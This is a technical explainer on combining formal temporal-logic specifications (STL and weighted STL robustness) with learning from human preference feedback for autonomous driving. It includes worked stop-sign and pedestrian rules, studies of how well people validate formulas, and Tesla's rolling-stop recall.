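# Safe and Personalised Control: Combining Formal Specifications with Human Preference Feedback

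## Background: rules, preferences and the problem of satisfying both

Safe and personalised control is the design of autonomous systems that always obey a fixed set of rules and, within those rules, behave the way a particular user likes. The usual example is a self-driving car. Traffic law determines where the car must stop, how fast it may go and when it must give way. It leaves open other choices, such as how early the car brakes and how closely it follows the car in front, and people have different preferences about these. Surveys cited in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) found that drivers' preferences about comfort and performance change with the situation. They also found that people tend to want an automated car to drive in a style other than their own, so an engineer cannot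 simply copy how the owner drives.

Safe and personalised control draws on two mature fields, formal methods and preference learning. Formal methods, which began in computer science, provide mathematically rigorous ways to state what a system must do and to prove that it does it. Preference learning, a branch of machine learning, uses a person's past choices to estimate what they would choose next. The two are hard to combine because a proof covers every behaviour a system could show, while a learned preference is based on the few behaviours that someone has compared.

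### The system and its model

A proof needs a model of how the system moves. Belta and Sadraddini (2019), in *Formal Methods for Control Synthesis*, write it as

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t), w(t)).

Here x is the state (for a car, perhaps position and speed), u is the input (throttle, brake, steering) and w is the disturbance, which covers anything the designer cannot choose, such as a slope, a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. The controller picks u based on what the system has observed so far. The model and controller together form the closed loop, and each run of the closed loop produces a trajectory, or signal, which records the relevant quantities over time. Rules and preferences both apply to trajectories rather than single moments. For example, whether a car can legally creep over a stop line at walking pace depends on whether it came to rest just before.

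The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designer assumes about w. The survey by Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes three cases. If there is no disturbance, the designer can plan one sequence of inputs in advance and check the single resulting trajectory. If w may take any value in some set, the controller has to react as the system runs, and the guarantee must cover every trajectory that could result. If the designer knows how likely each disturbance is, the guarantee can be that the closed loop satisfies the rules with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε.

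### Verification and synthesis

A specification states precisely what a system's behaviour must satisfy. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi et al., 2023) describes two uses for specifications, verification and synthesis. Verification takes a model that already has a controller and checks whether its executions satisfy the specification. It either confirms that they do or produces a counterexample, which is a run that violates the specification. Synthesis takes a model without a controller and produces either a control strategy that satisfies the specification or evidence that no such strategy exists. Engineers call a synthesised controller correct by construction.

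Ordinary testing is a weak substitute because it finds a fault only if someone happens to try the conditions that trigger it. The same monograph describes an autonomous vehicle with a planner that drew the path, a safety system that braked hard when the vehicle strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. Each part was simple to build. But on a tight turn into traffic beside a concrete barrier, the slow-moving vehicle could not steer quickly enough to follow its path and headed for the barrier. The safety system then slowed it further, which tightened the steering limit, and the vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of the intersection. Analysis traced the fault to an unlucky choice of parameters for the shape of the planned paths.

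Wongpiromsarn and colleagues state that the proof's guarantee covers the model, not the actual system. If the model assumes that pedestrians never run, a theorem about the car's distance from pedestrians no longer applies when a pedestrian runs.

### Linear temporal logic

English is too imprecise for either task, so designers write specifications in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. The best known is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements such as "the robot is in the kitchen" that are either true or false at each step. A trajectory is treated as a sequence of steps, each labelled with the propositions true at that step, and each sequence either satisfies a given formula or does not.

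LTL combines the logical operators "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (⇒) with the temporal operators "next", "until" (U), "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□). For example, ◇Goal ∧ □¬Bad expresses a common robot task, reaching a goal while avoiding a bad region. Operators can also be nested. □(request ⇒ ◇response) requires that a response follow every request, and □◇kitchen requires that the robot keep returning to the kitchen forever.

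*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a robot in a small office. The robot must keep visiting the kitchen, go to the meeting room straight after each visit, recharge periodically, stay within wifi range and keep off an epoxy floor. One trajectory satisfies the formula. Another violates it by leaving wifi range briefly, just as it would by staying out of range all day. The example also unintentionally shows how precisely a formula must be written. For the epoxy floor, the printed formula contains ¬□epoxy, "not always on epoxy", which the robot satisfies by being off the epoxy for a single step. The rule as stated in words is □¬epoxy, "always not on epoxy".

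### Signal temporal logic and robustness

LTL can state that a car eventually stops, but not that it stops within four seconds. It also has no numerical predicates, so "close to a pedestrian" has to be supplied as a ready-made proposition. Metric temporal logic attaches time intervals to the operators, so ◇[4,5] φ means that φ comes true between four and five time units from now. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, also adds numerical predicates. It replaces true-or-false propositions with predicates of the form f(s(t)) ≥ 0, where s(t) is the value of the signal at time t and f turns that value into a number. For example, "at least two metres from the pedestrian" becomes distance − 2 ≥ 0. In an example from later work by Maler and Nickovic, a signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value,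 and whenever a trigger rises, |x| must fall below 1 within 600 time units and then remain there for at least 300.

STL's added detail makes synthesis harder. Synthesis from LTL is generally decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always settle the problem, but Tumova and colleagues note that synthesis from STL over continuous signals generally is not. Much practical work therefore uses discrete time steps and a bounded time horizon.

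An STL formula is a predicate or a combination of smaller formulas. Because predicates produce numbers, one can ask by how much a trajectory satisfies a formula as well as whether it does. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed such a graded reading for metric temporal logic, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, gave the version for STL that most later work on preferences uses. The resulting number is the robustness, written ρ. One computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

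| Formula | Holds at time t when | Robustness ρ at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(s) ≥ 0 | f(s(t)) ≥ 0 | f(s(t)) |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | both hold | min of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | at least one holds | max of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| □[a,b] φ | φ holds at every time from t+a to t+b | min of ρ(φ, t′) over those times |
| ◇[a,b] φ | φ holds at some time from t+a to t+b | max of ρ(φ, t′) over those times |
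| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ holds at some t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ₁ holds from t until just before t′ | max over t′ of the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ₁, t″) before t′ |

"And" and "always" use the minimum because the weakest part or worst moment determines how securely the requirement is met. "Or" and "eventually" use the maximum because they need only one success.

Karagulle and colleagues illustrate the computation with a signal that has two components and four time steps. Their formula, ◇(−s₁ ≥ 0 ∧ s₂ ≥ 0), is true if at some step s₁ is at most zero and s₂ is at least zero.

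| Step | s₁ | s₂ | −s₁ | min(−s₁, s₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The "and" gives the last column, and "eventually" takes the maximum of that column, so the robustness is 2. Both conditions hold at step 3 with a margin of 2. If "always" replaces "eventually", the robustness is the column's minimum, −1, and the signal violates the formula because of step 0 alone.

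Nested operators work the same way. Belta and Sadraddini use the signal s = 0, 1, 2, 3, … and the formula □[0,3] ◇[0,2] (s² ≤ 10), which requires that, for each of four consecutive time points starting with the current one, s² is at most 10 at that point or within the two steps after it. Because s² only grows, the margin 10 − s² is always largest at the earliest point. Starting at time 0, the best margins for the four points are 10, 9, 6 and 1, so the robustness is 1, the smallest of them. Starting at time 1, they are 9, 6, 1 and −6, so the robustness is −6 and the formula fails.

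Soundness is the most important property for what follows. It means that a trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates the formula if its robustness is negative. A robustness of exactly zero is inconclusive in general, although Belta and Sadraddini count it as satisfaction for formulas without negations.

Because robustness is sound, it reliably tests whether a drive obeys the rules, but it does not measure how much people like the drive. A single predicate at a single moment determines its value, so two drives with the same worst moment receive the same value even if the rest of each drive feels very different. The minimum also compares whatever quantities the designer includes, even metres with metres per second, so changing the units can change which drive scores higher.

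### Learning from people's choices

Designers learn users' tastes by asking them for feedback. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) lists the usual forms: comparisons of two behaviours, rankings of several, and demonstrations, in which the user performs the task. Pairwise preferences, in which a person says which of two behaviours they prefer, are the simplest to collect and model.

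People are not perfectly consistent, so the standard model of such answers is a probabilistic one, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every option i has a positive strength p(i), and the probability that a person prefers i to j is

P(i ≻ j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)).

It is convenient to write each strength as the exponential of a score, p(i) = exp(r(i)). Dividing through by exp(r(i)) then gives

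P(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))),

the logistic function of the difference in scores. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on correcting learned models of the world from human preferences, states the formula in this form for two segments of a trajectory. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance either way. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73 per cent, a lead of 2 to 88 and a lead of 3 to 95.

In practice, the designer has the user's answers and wants to infer the scores. The score is usually a function of the behaviour with adjustable parameters, ranging from a weighted sum of a few features to a neural network. Fitting means choosing the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Equivalently, it means minimising the sum of −log P over all the comparisons, where P is the model's probability for the answer the user gave. The designer can then apply the score to behaviours the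 user has never seen. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two ways to use the score with language models, which are to generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score, or to train the system further with the score as the reward. Both can also be applied to trajectories.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves each predicted probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model fitted in this way is a proxy built from comparisons, not an absolute measure. Robustness, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, has a zero that marks the border between keeping a rule and breaking it.

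### Why neither tool is enough

A formula separates lawful trajectories from unlawful ones but does not rank the lawful ones. Belta and Sadraddini illustrate this with a point moving in a plane. It must stay in one region for three consecutive steps during the first fifteen, reach a second region between steps 15 and 30, and never enter a third. They compute one trajectory that does this with the least control effort and another that does it with the largest robustness. The specification favours neither, so the designer has to add a cost function to choose between them, and the choice of that function is, in their words, "ad hoc". In a car with a passenger, the passenger's preferences should guide this choice. There can be many lawful options, and Karagulle and colleagues simulated a hundred different lawful ways to approach the same stop sign.

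A learned score fails in the opposite direction. Suppose a road has a limit of 50 km/h and a user repeatedly compares trips at 40 and 48 km/h, choosing the faster one 83 times in 100. If the score is proportional to speed, the best fit is about 0.2 points per km/h. The fitted model then predicts a probability of about 97 per cent that the user would choose a trip at 65 km/h over one at 48. It extends the preference for speed past the limit because the data include no comparisons involving speeding and the formula for P does not account for the limit. A richer set of features may make this error less likely but does not rule it out. In the 2024 experiments of Karagulle and colleagues, standard preference models chose unlawful behaviour over lawful behaviour even though their features included the robustness value.

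Sometimes a model correctly learns that a user wants something unlawful, such as rolling slowly past a stop sign instead of stopping. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay point out that methods that learn from feedback generally assume people prefer and demonstrate safe behaviour. This assumption is most dangerous when users cannot judge safety reliably. For example, a passenger watching two simulated approaches to a crossing may not realise that one would leave too little room to brake.

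Given a short list of complete trajectories, one can discard those that violate the formula and choose the highest-scoring one that remains, as long as at least one satisfies the formula. But a car in traffic has no such list. Its controller must choose an input before the pedestrian moves, and that input must leave a way to satisfy the formula for each thing she may do next. Synthesis methods can search for such inputs because an STL formula translates into constraints that standard optimisation software accepts, but an arbitrary learned score may not translate into such constraints.

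Karagulle and colleagues turn these difficulties into three requirements for a preference-learning method in a safety-critical setting. Expressivity means the model is rich enough to capture what users prefer. Safety means it ranks behaviour that follows the rules above behaviour that breaks them, even if the training data contain few violations. Usability in control design means a designer can use the learned model to synthesise a correct-by-construction controller.

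Expressivity and safety conflict when a user prefers an unlawful option, because a model that meets the safety requirement must get that choice wrong. The method in the 2024 paper leaves such answers unsatisfied. Expressivity can therefore only mean the ability to capture preferences among lawful behaviours, and even this is not guaranteed. The method attaches adjustable positive weights to the parts of an STL formula and uses the weighted robustness as the score. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* that, for some formulas, no choice of weights can produce certain rankings of a set of lawful trajectories.

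The safety requirement is also narrower than its name suggests. It concerns how a model ranks behaviours, and "safe" means only "satisfies the formula", so it excludes dangers that the rules do not cover. A correct ranking also cannot ensure lawful driving if every available option is unlawful. The designer needs a controller that keeps a lawful option available, which is why usability in control design is one of the three requirements. Usability has the least evidence of the three in the 2024 paper. The experiments tested how well the method predicts people's choices and whether it ranks lawful behaviour higher, but the paper left the step from learned formula to working controller for future work.

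## Writing the safety rules and deciding what to leave open

A designer starts with rules in words, such as "stop at the stop sign" and "let pedestrians cross". The designer has to turn each rule into a formula and decide whether it is hard, meaning it must hold on every drive, or soft, meaning the car may trade it against other aims. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, observe that wanting a system to behave "as desired" is very ambiguous. "Stop at the stop sign" doesn't specify which part of the car must be behind the line, how slow counts as stopped, or when the car may move off again, and the formula permits any behaviour it doesn't rule out.

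### The stop-sign rule

Karagulle and colleagues write the rule for their simulated stop sign as

φ_stop = ◇□(x − x_stop ≥ 0 ∧ v = 0) ∧ □(v ≥ 0),

where x is the car's position, x_stop the position of the sign and v the car's speed. The bracket after ◇□ describes a car standing still in the right place. "Eventually always" requires that from some moment on the car stays in that condition. The last clause forbids reversing. Everything else is open, so the car may brake early or late, gently or hard, and may creep forward before it finally halts. A car that rolls past the sign without its speed ever reaching zero violates the formula.

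On a finite recording, ◇□ requires only that the bracketed condition hold at the last recorded moment, because that moment counts as the point from which the condition "always" holds. A car that comes to rest in the final tenth of a second therefore passes.

The inequality in the formula also seems to be reversed. The paper's text requires the car to stop before the stop sign, but if x grows in the direction of travel, x − x_stop ≥ 0 means the car is at the sign or past it. The paper's pedestrian formula uses the opposite inequality for "before the crosswalk". Working through a few approaches to the stop sign by hand reveals this fault and two others.

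| Approach | Should the rule allow it? | Formula as printed | With the inequality reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 2 m before the sign and waits | Yes | Violated | Satisfied |
| Stops 2 m past the sign and waits | No | Satisfied | Violated |
| Rolls through at walking pace | No | Violated | Violated |
| Stops 80 m before the sign and stays there | No | Violated | Satisfied |
| Stops 1 m before the sign, then drives on | Yes | Violated | Violated |

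Reversing the inequality repairs the first two cases but lets the car park 80 metres short. The last row matters less in an experiment whose recordings end at the stop, but in a real car the formula would forbid ever leaving the junction. One way to allow departure is to use "until":

(x ≤ x_stop) U (v = 0 ∧ x_stop − 2 ≤ x ≤ x_stop).

The car must stay behind the sign until it has come to rest within two metres of it. This formula does not constrain the car after that, so giving way to other traffic would need a separate rule.

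### The pedestrian rule

For a car approaching a crosswalk, Karagulle and colleagues use

φ_pedes = □[(p ∧ x − x_cross ≤ 0) ⇒ ((x − x_cross ≤ 0) U ¬p) ∧ (v ≤ v_lim)].

Here p is true while a pedestrian is present, x_cross is the position of the crosswalk and v_lim is a speed limit. The part before the arrow is true when a pedestrian is present and the car has not yet passed the crosswalk. At each such moment, the car's speed must be within the limit, and the car must stay before the crosswalk until the pedestrian has gone. It can do so by stopping completely or by slowing down enough to arrive after the pedestrian has left.

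For a car that obeys the rule, the robustness is the smaller of its closest distance to the crosswalk and the smallest gap between its speed and the limit, both measured while a pedestrian is present. Moments without a pedestrian don't affect the result because the rule requires nothing of the car then. If the closest distance is 4 metres and the smallest gap is 3 metres per second, the robustness is 3.

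Two details could surprise a designer. By the usual conventions, the arrow applies to the speed limit too, so the formula sets no limit when no pedestrian is present. "Until" also requires its second part to come true eventually, so a car that has waited the whole time still violates the rule if the recording ends while the pedestrian is crossing. For cases like this, logicians use a weaker "until" that does not require the awaited event to happen.

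### Why lawful stops all score zero

The condition v = 0 causes a different problem, which affects preference learning even when the formula is right. STL has no predicate for equality, so the designer writes v = 0 as two inequalities, v ≥ 0 ∧ −v ≥ 0. Their combined robustness is the smaller of v and −v, which is never positive. For example, it is 0 at a standstill and −2 at a speed of 2.

That zero becomes the score of the whole formula. Suppose one car stops 1 metre before the sign and another stops 3 metres before it. With the inequality reversed, as above, their distance margins are 1 and 3, but "and" takes the smaller of the distance margin and the zero from the speed condition, so both cars score 0. Positive weights do not help, because any weight times zero is zero. All lawful stops therefore tie, and the score cannot reflect any user's preference among them.

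Karagulle and colleagues point out that such formulas are common in driving, where rules often involve a full stop, and propose a fix. The designer adds a true/false signal b to the recording, with b = +∞ when the equality holds and b = −∞ otherwise, and replaces the equality in the formula with b. At a standstill, "and" now compares the distance margin with +∞ and returns the margin, so the two cars score 1 and 3. If the car never stops, the score is −∞, which clearly indicates a violation.

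The stop-sign formula needs this repair in two places, although the paper describes only one. The clause □(v ≥ 0) has a robustness equal to the lowest speed on the drive, which is zero for any car that stops. If left unchanged, this clause makes both scores zero again. A second true/false signal, for "not reversing", removes the tie. The paper's experiments ranked lawful stops successfully, which would have been impossible if every score were zero, so the software presumably handled this clause somehow.

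A simpler option is to count any speed up to 0.1 metres per second as stopped. In the ordinary predicate 0.1 − |v| ≥ 0, the value of 0.1 − |v| can be positive but never exceeds 0.1. In the unweighted robustness, this would cap the whole score at 0.1, and the cars at 1 and 3 metres would tie again. The true/false signal avoids the cap, but it no longer grades violations, since passing the sign at 1 km/h and at 50 km/h both give −∞.

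A designer probably needs both devices, because the measured speed of a real car is rarely exactly zero. The signal b would then be true whenever the speed is below some tolerance. Choosing that tolerance is a safety decision, because 0.1 metres per second allows for sensor noise, but at 2.5 a rolling stop would count as lawful.

### Where to draw the boundary

The weighted method of Karagulle and colleagues uses positive weights, which cannot change the sign of the robustness, so every requirement in the formula is a hard rule. The user's preferences can affect only the choice among trajectories that satisfy the whole formula, and each clause the designer adds shrinks that set.

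Strict safety rules can leave almost no room for user preferences. If the stop-sign formula also required the car to halt between 1.0 and 1.1 metres from the sign and to brake at exactly 2 m/s², every approach that satisfied it from a given speed would feel the same, and asking users what they prefer would be pointless. Hard rules can also make the task impossible. A car travelling at 50 km/h that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk 30 metres ahead, the car must brake at about 3.2 m/s² to stop in time. If gentle braking is a hard rule, no controller can satisfy both it and the pedestrian rule. Gentle braking should therefore be a soft rule, which the car can break when someone is in the way.

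Leaving out too much has the opposite effect. The pedestrian formula sets no speed limit on an empty road, so a model that has learned that its user likes speed can drive at any speed there and still satisfy the specification.

A reasonable test for whether a rule should be hard is who bears the risk if the car breaks it. A passenger can accept firmer braking for a shorter trip, but can't accept a risk on behalf of a pedestrian on the crosswalk. Many quantities call for both a hard rule and some room for preference. For example, a designer might fix a minimum gap of two seconds to the car in front and let the user choose any longer gap, since the minimum protects other people and the choice above it is mostly about comfort.

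Tesla's driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving, once let users decide whether the car would follow a legal requirement. According to Tesla's recall filing with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), test versions from October 2020 included a rolling-stop function that, when turned on, let the car pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour (about 2.5 metres per second) without stopping. The car did this only if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and the roads entering the junction had speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

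The conditions in the filing amount to a fairly careful specification. Tesla's engineers could in principle have written it in temporal logic and proved that the car obeyed it. The proof would not have prevented the recall, because traffic law requires a full stop whether or not anyone is nearby.

Driving profiles raise a similar question about speed. In October 2025 Tesla introduced a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its Hurry profile. After drivers posted accounts of cars exceeding speed limits, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information, and that the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law. Earlier that month the agency had opened a wider investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and driven against traffic.

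More frequent lane changes within the speed limit are ordinary personalisation, but a profile that lets the car exceed the limit turns a hard rule into a soft one. Making the driver responsible does not remove the risk, since drivers were also responsible for supervising the cars that Tesla recalled in 2022.

### Can people check a formula?

Verification takes the formula as given. Validation checks that the formula captures what people meant, which cannot be proved mathematically because the intention exists only in people's heads. Researchers often recommend temporal logic as readable, but *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found little testing behind that claim. It identified 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on anyone except their own authors.

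They then ran a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case gave a starting position and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. The participant had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

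Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among three answers would average 33 per cent. Neither the English text nor the trees produced significantly better results than the formulas, although participants preferred the text. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but their confidence was equally high whether they were right or wrong.

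The pattern of errors is more worrying than the average. Participants approved sound specifications more often than not, but they did the same with specifications that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stop looking once they find one plan that wins. A safety check requires searching for a plan that fails.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to prompt that search. They gave 55 participants a similar game and asked them to judge specifications as valid or invalid. Some participants had to support each answer by drawing trajectories, either three that met the specification and won the game (for valid) or one that met it and lost (for invalid). For one group, the software also rejected trajectories that broke the specification. This group scored 67 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the group that drew trajectories without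 such feedback and 62 per cent for a control group that drew none. The differences were not significant, even though the groups that drew trajectories spent about twice as long on the task. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, higher than in the earlier study, but guessing between two answers would already give 50 per cent, so it is not clear that people did much better.

Both studies used an artificial game, a single session and many beginners, so they do not measure how well a trained safety engineer would check a traffic rule. But the specifications were much simpler than a full set of driving rules, and published formulas show that experts make mistakes too. The stop-sign inequality is one example. Another is in the survey by Manganaris and colleagues, where the rule that a robot must stay out of a conference room whenever the room is busy is printed as □C_busy ⇒ ¬C, without brackets around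 the implication. Under the usual conventions, this means that if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the start. The robot may therefore enter during a meeting as long as the room is free at some other time.

People seem to do better when they judge one behaviour at a time. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study by Greenman and others, in which students and researchers who already knew LTL decided whether a single trace satisfied a formula. Their accuracy was higher, though their training and the simpler choice of answers may explain part of the difference. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) also reports more encouraging results. People with no training in logic could use a tool called ASQ-IT to form and understand temporal-logic queries about an agent's behaviour, though their mistakes included confusing "behind" with "in front of"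 and ignoring constraints on what happens along the way. These results do not contradict the studies of validation, because describing a behaviour one wants to see is easier than foreseeing every behaviour a rule allows.

This is a reason to generate examples automatically. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates the dangerous traffic situations in an international standard into STL, the researchers used a debugger that takes a formula and produces a signal satisfying it. The person writing the formula checks whether the signal matches what they meant and revises the formula if it doesn't. The researchers found the tool useful even for people with a background in logic, including themselves. Hurley and colleagues propose choosing examples by robustness, because trajectories that barely satisfy a formula are likely to be edge cases that follow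 the rule as written but defeat its purpose. However, when the inequality in the stop-sign rule is reversed, the car parked 80 metres short satisfies the formula by a large margin. A designer should therefore look both at examples that barely satisfy the formula and at those that satisfy it by the largest margins.

### Inferring the rules from behaviour

A designer can collect examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and let an algorithm search for a formula that separates them, instead of writing the formula by hand. Many formulas usually fit a finite set of examples, and algorithms commonly choose the shortest. If every good example comes from a driver who never exceeded 40 km/h, "always below 40" may fit the data perfectly even though nobody intended that rule. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* identifies this as a known weakness of learning from demonstrations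 alone, which can constrain the robot too much. Its method also uses the teacher's verdicts on the robot's own attempts.

The recordings may also be wrong. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with sensor faults and lost data by treating each recorded trace as one of several that could have occurred. The designer sets a bound k on the number of true/false entries that may be wrong. For example, a two-step recording might have proposition a true only at the first step and proposition b true only at the second. With k = 1, the candidates are the recording itself and the four versions with one entry flipped. The algorithm looks for a short formula that agrees with at least one candidate for each recording, apart from a permitted share of errors. In the paper's tests, it recovered formulas closer to the true ones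 than existing methods did.

This tolerance can hide violations of safety rules. If a driver rolls past a stop sign, the recording has no "stopped" entry. With k = 1, the algorithm may treat the missing entry as a sensor fault and count the drive as an example of stopping. The bound therefore needs to come from knowledge of the sensors, not from whichever value gives the neatest formula.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes an algorithm that chooses its own examples. It keeps a list of every formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the answers so far. It then picks two formulas from the list, constructs a trace that satisfies only one of them, and asks the teacher whether that trace is acceptable. Each answer rules out at least one formula and often many more.

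In one example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point the algorithm's best guess is a formula that requires only a later delivery, while another candidate also forbids a second pickup in between. The algorithm shows the teacher a robot that picks up twice and then delivers. The teacher rejects this, so the algorithm discards the weaker formula. The process takes 20 questions, or 16 if the teacher also explains in words that a delivery should follow each pickup.

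In experiments on 36 target formulas, the algorithm found every one when it compared all the remaining candidates. On average it needed fewer than seven questions beyond an initial ten labelled traces, even though the list could hold millions of candidates. The teacher judges single behaviours, which people are good at, and never has to read a formula.

The teacher in these experiments was a program that always labelled traces correctly. A person will sometimes make a mistake, and because the algorithm deletes every formula that disagrees with an answer, one wrong label can delete the right formula. The algorithm is also guaranteed to find the right formula only if that formula is among those it searches. When the algorithm stops before comparing all rivals, Roy and Huang instead offer a statistical guarantee that the probability of accepting a formula that mislabels more than a fraction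 ε of traces is below a chosen δ. With ε at 1 per cent, an accepted formula could still be wrong about every drive in which a child runs into the road, if such drives make up less than 1 per cent of the traces.

In a personalised system, who labels the examples also matters. If a user labels rolling stops as acceptable, the algorithm learns a rule that permits them, so a hard rule needs examples labelled by someone applying the law.

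### Translating rules from plain language

Language models can now draft a formula from an English sentence. A parser can check that the formula is well formed but not that it has the right meaning. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) treats checking the meaning as a central problem for users without training in logic. In its approach, the model explains which part of the formula corresponds to which part of the sentence. The paper also discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

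Such an explanation helps a reader find an omitted clause. It is weaker evidence that the formula is right, because a model may produce a fluent explanation of a wrong translation. Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues also liked English versions of formulas best but did not check them any more accurately. For example, a model could reasonably translate "Wait until the pedestrian has crossed" using the ordinary "until". Its explanation would match the sentence word for word, but the formula would count a car that is still waiting when the recording ends as breaking the rule.

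Some translation errors come from vague wording in the original rule. "Slow down near the crosswalk" gives no distance, speed or time at which the rule stops applying, so a translator has to invent them. *ClarifySTL* (2026) uses a language-model agent to clarify the requirement with the user before translating it into STL. This lets the user choose the numbers, but they may still choose badly. A passenger can say what "near" means for comfort, but an engineer should set the distance that protects a pedestrian, because it depends on braking performance and reaction time.

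A practical way to check a translated or inferred formula is to have someone who knows the rule, but has not seen the formula, label a set of test drives as lawful or unlawful. The set should include barely lawful and barely unlawful drives, as well as odd ones such as the car that parks far short of the sign. A monitor can then evaluate the formula on each drive automatically, and every disagreement points to an error in either the formula or the label.

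## Expressing preferences as weights inside the rules

A formula ranks the trajectories that satisfy it by their robustness, but the ranking is the same for every user. Weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL) lets the designer change the ranking by assigning a positive weight to each part of the formula and to each time point inside "always" and "eventually". WSTL multiplies each margin by its weight before comparing it with the others, so different weights can rank the same trajectories differently.

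### How the weights enter the score

Karagulle and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, compute the weighted robustness r from the inside of the formula outwards, just as for ordinary robustness:

| Formula | Weighted robustness r at time t |
|---|---|
| f(s) ≥ 0 | f(s(t)) |
| ¬φ | −r(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | min of w₁ · r(φ₁, t) and w₂ · r(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | max of w₁ · r(φ₁, t) and w₂ · r(φ₂, t) |
| □[a,b] φ | min of w(t′) · r(φ, t′) over the times t′ from t+a to t+b |
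| ◇[a,b] φ | max of w(t′) · r(φ, t′) over those times |

"Until" has two lists of weights, one for each of its parts. If every weight is 1, r equals the ordinary robustness. Even a short formula can have many weights, because "always" over 21 time steps has 21 of them.

For example, Karagulle and colleagues add weights to the formula ◇(−s₁ ≥ 0 ∧ s₂ ≥ 0), which had a robustness of 2 on the four-step signal in the background section. They give the two parts of "and" the weights 1 and 2, and the four steps of "eventually" the weights 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2.

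| Step | 1 · (−s₁) | 2 · s₂ | Smaller of the two | Weight of the step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The weighted robustness is the largest product, 6, which now comes from step 2 instead of step 3. With "always" in place of "eventually", the score would be −1.5, and the signal would still violate the formula because of step 0.

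Weights on time points can express a preference for finishing early. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) introduced WSTL and gives the example of a signal that must rise above zero at some point within five steps. If one signal reaches 1 at step 1 and another reaches 1 at step 5, both have an ordinary robustness score of 1. With weights that fall evenly from 1 at step 0 to 0.5 at step 5, the early signal scores 0.9 and the late one 0.5.

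### Why no weights can favour a violation

The weighted score is sound, like ordinary robustness. The proof starts with the simplest formulas and works up to show that r and ρ have the same sign for every formula, trajectory and time.

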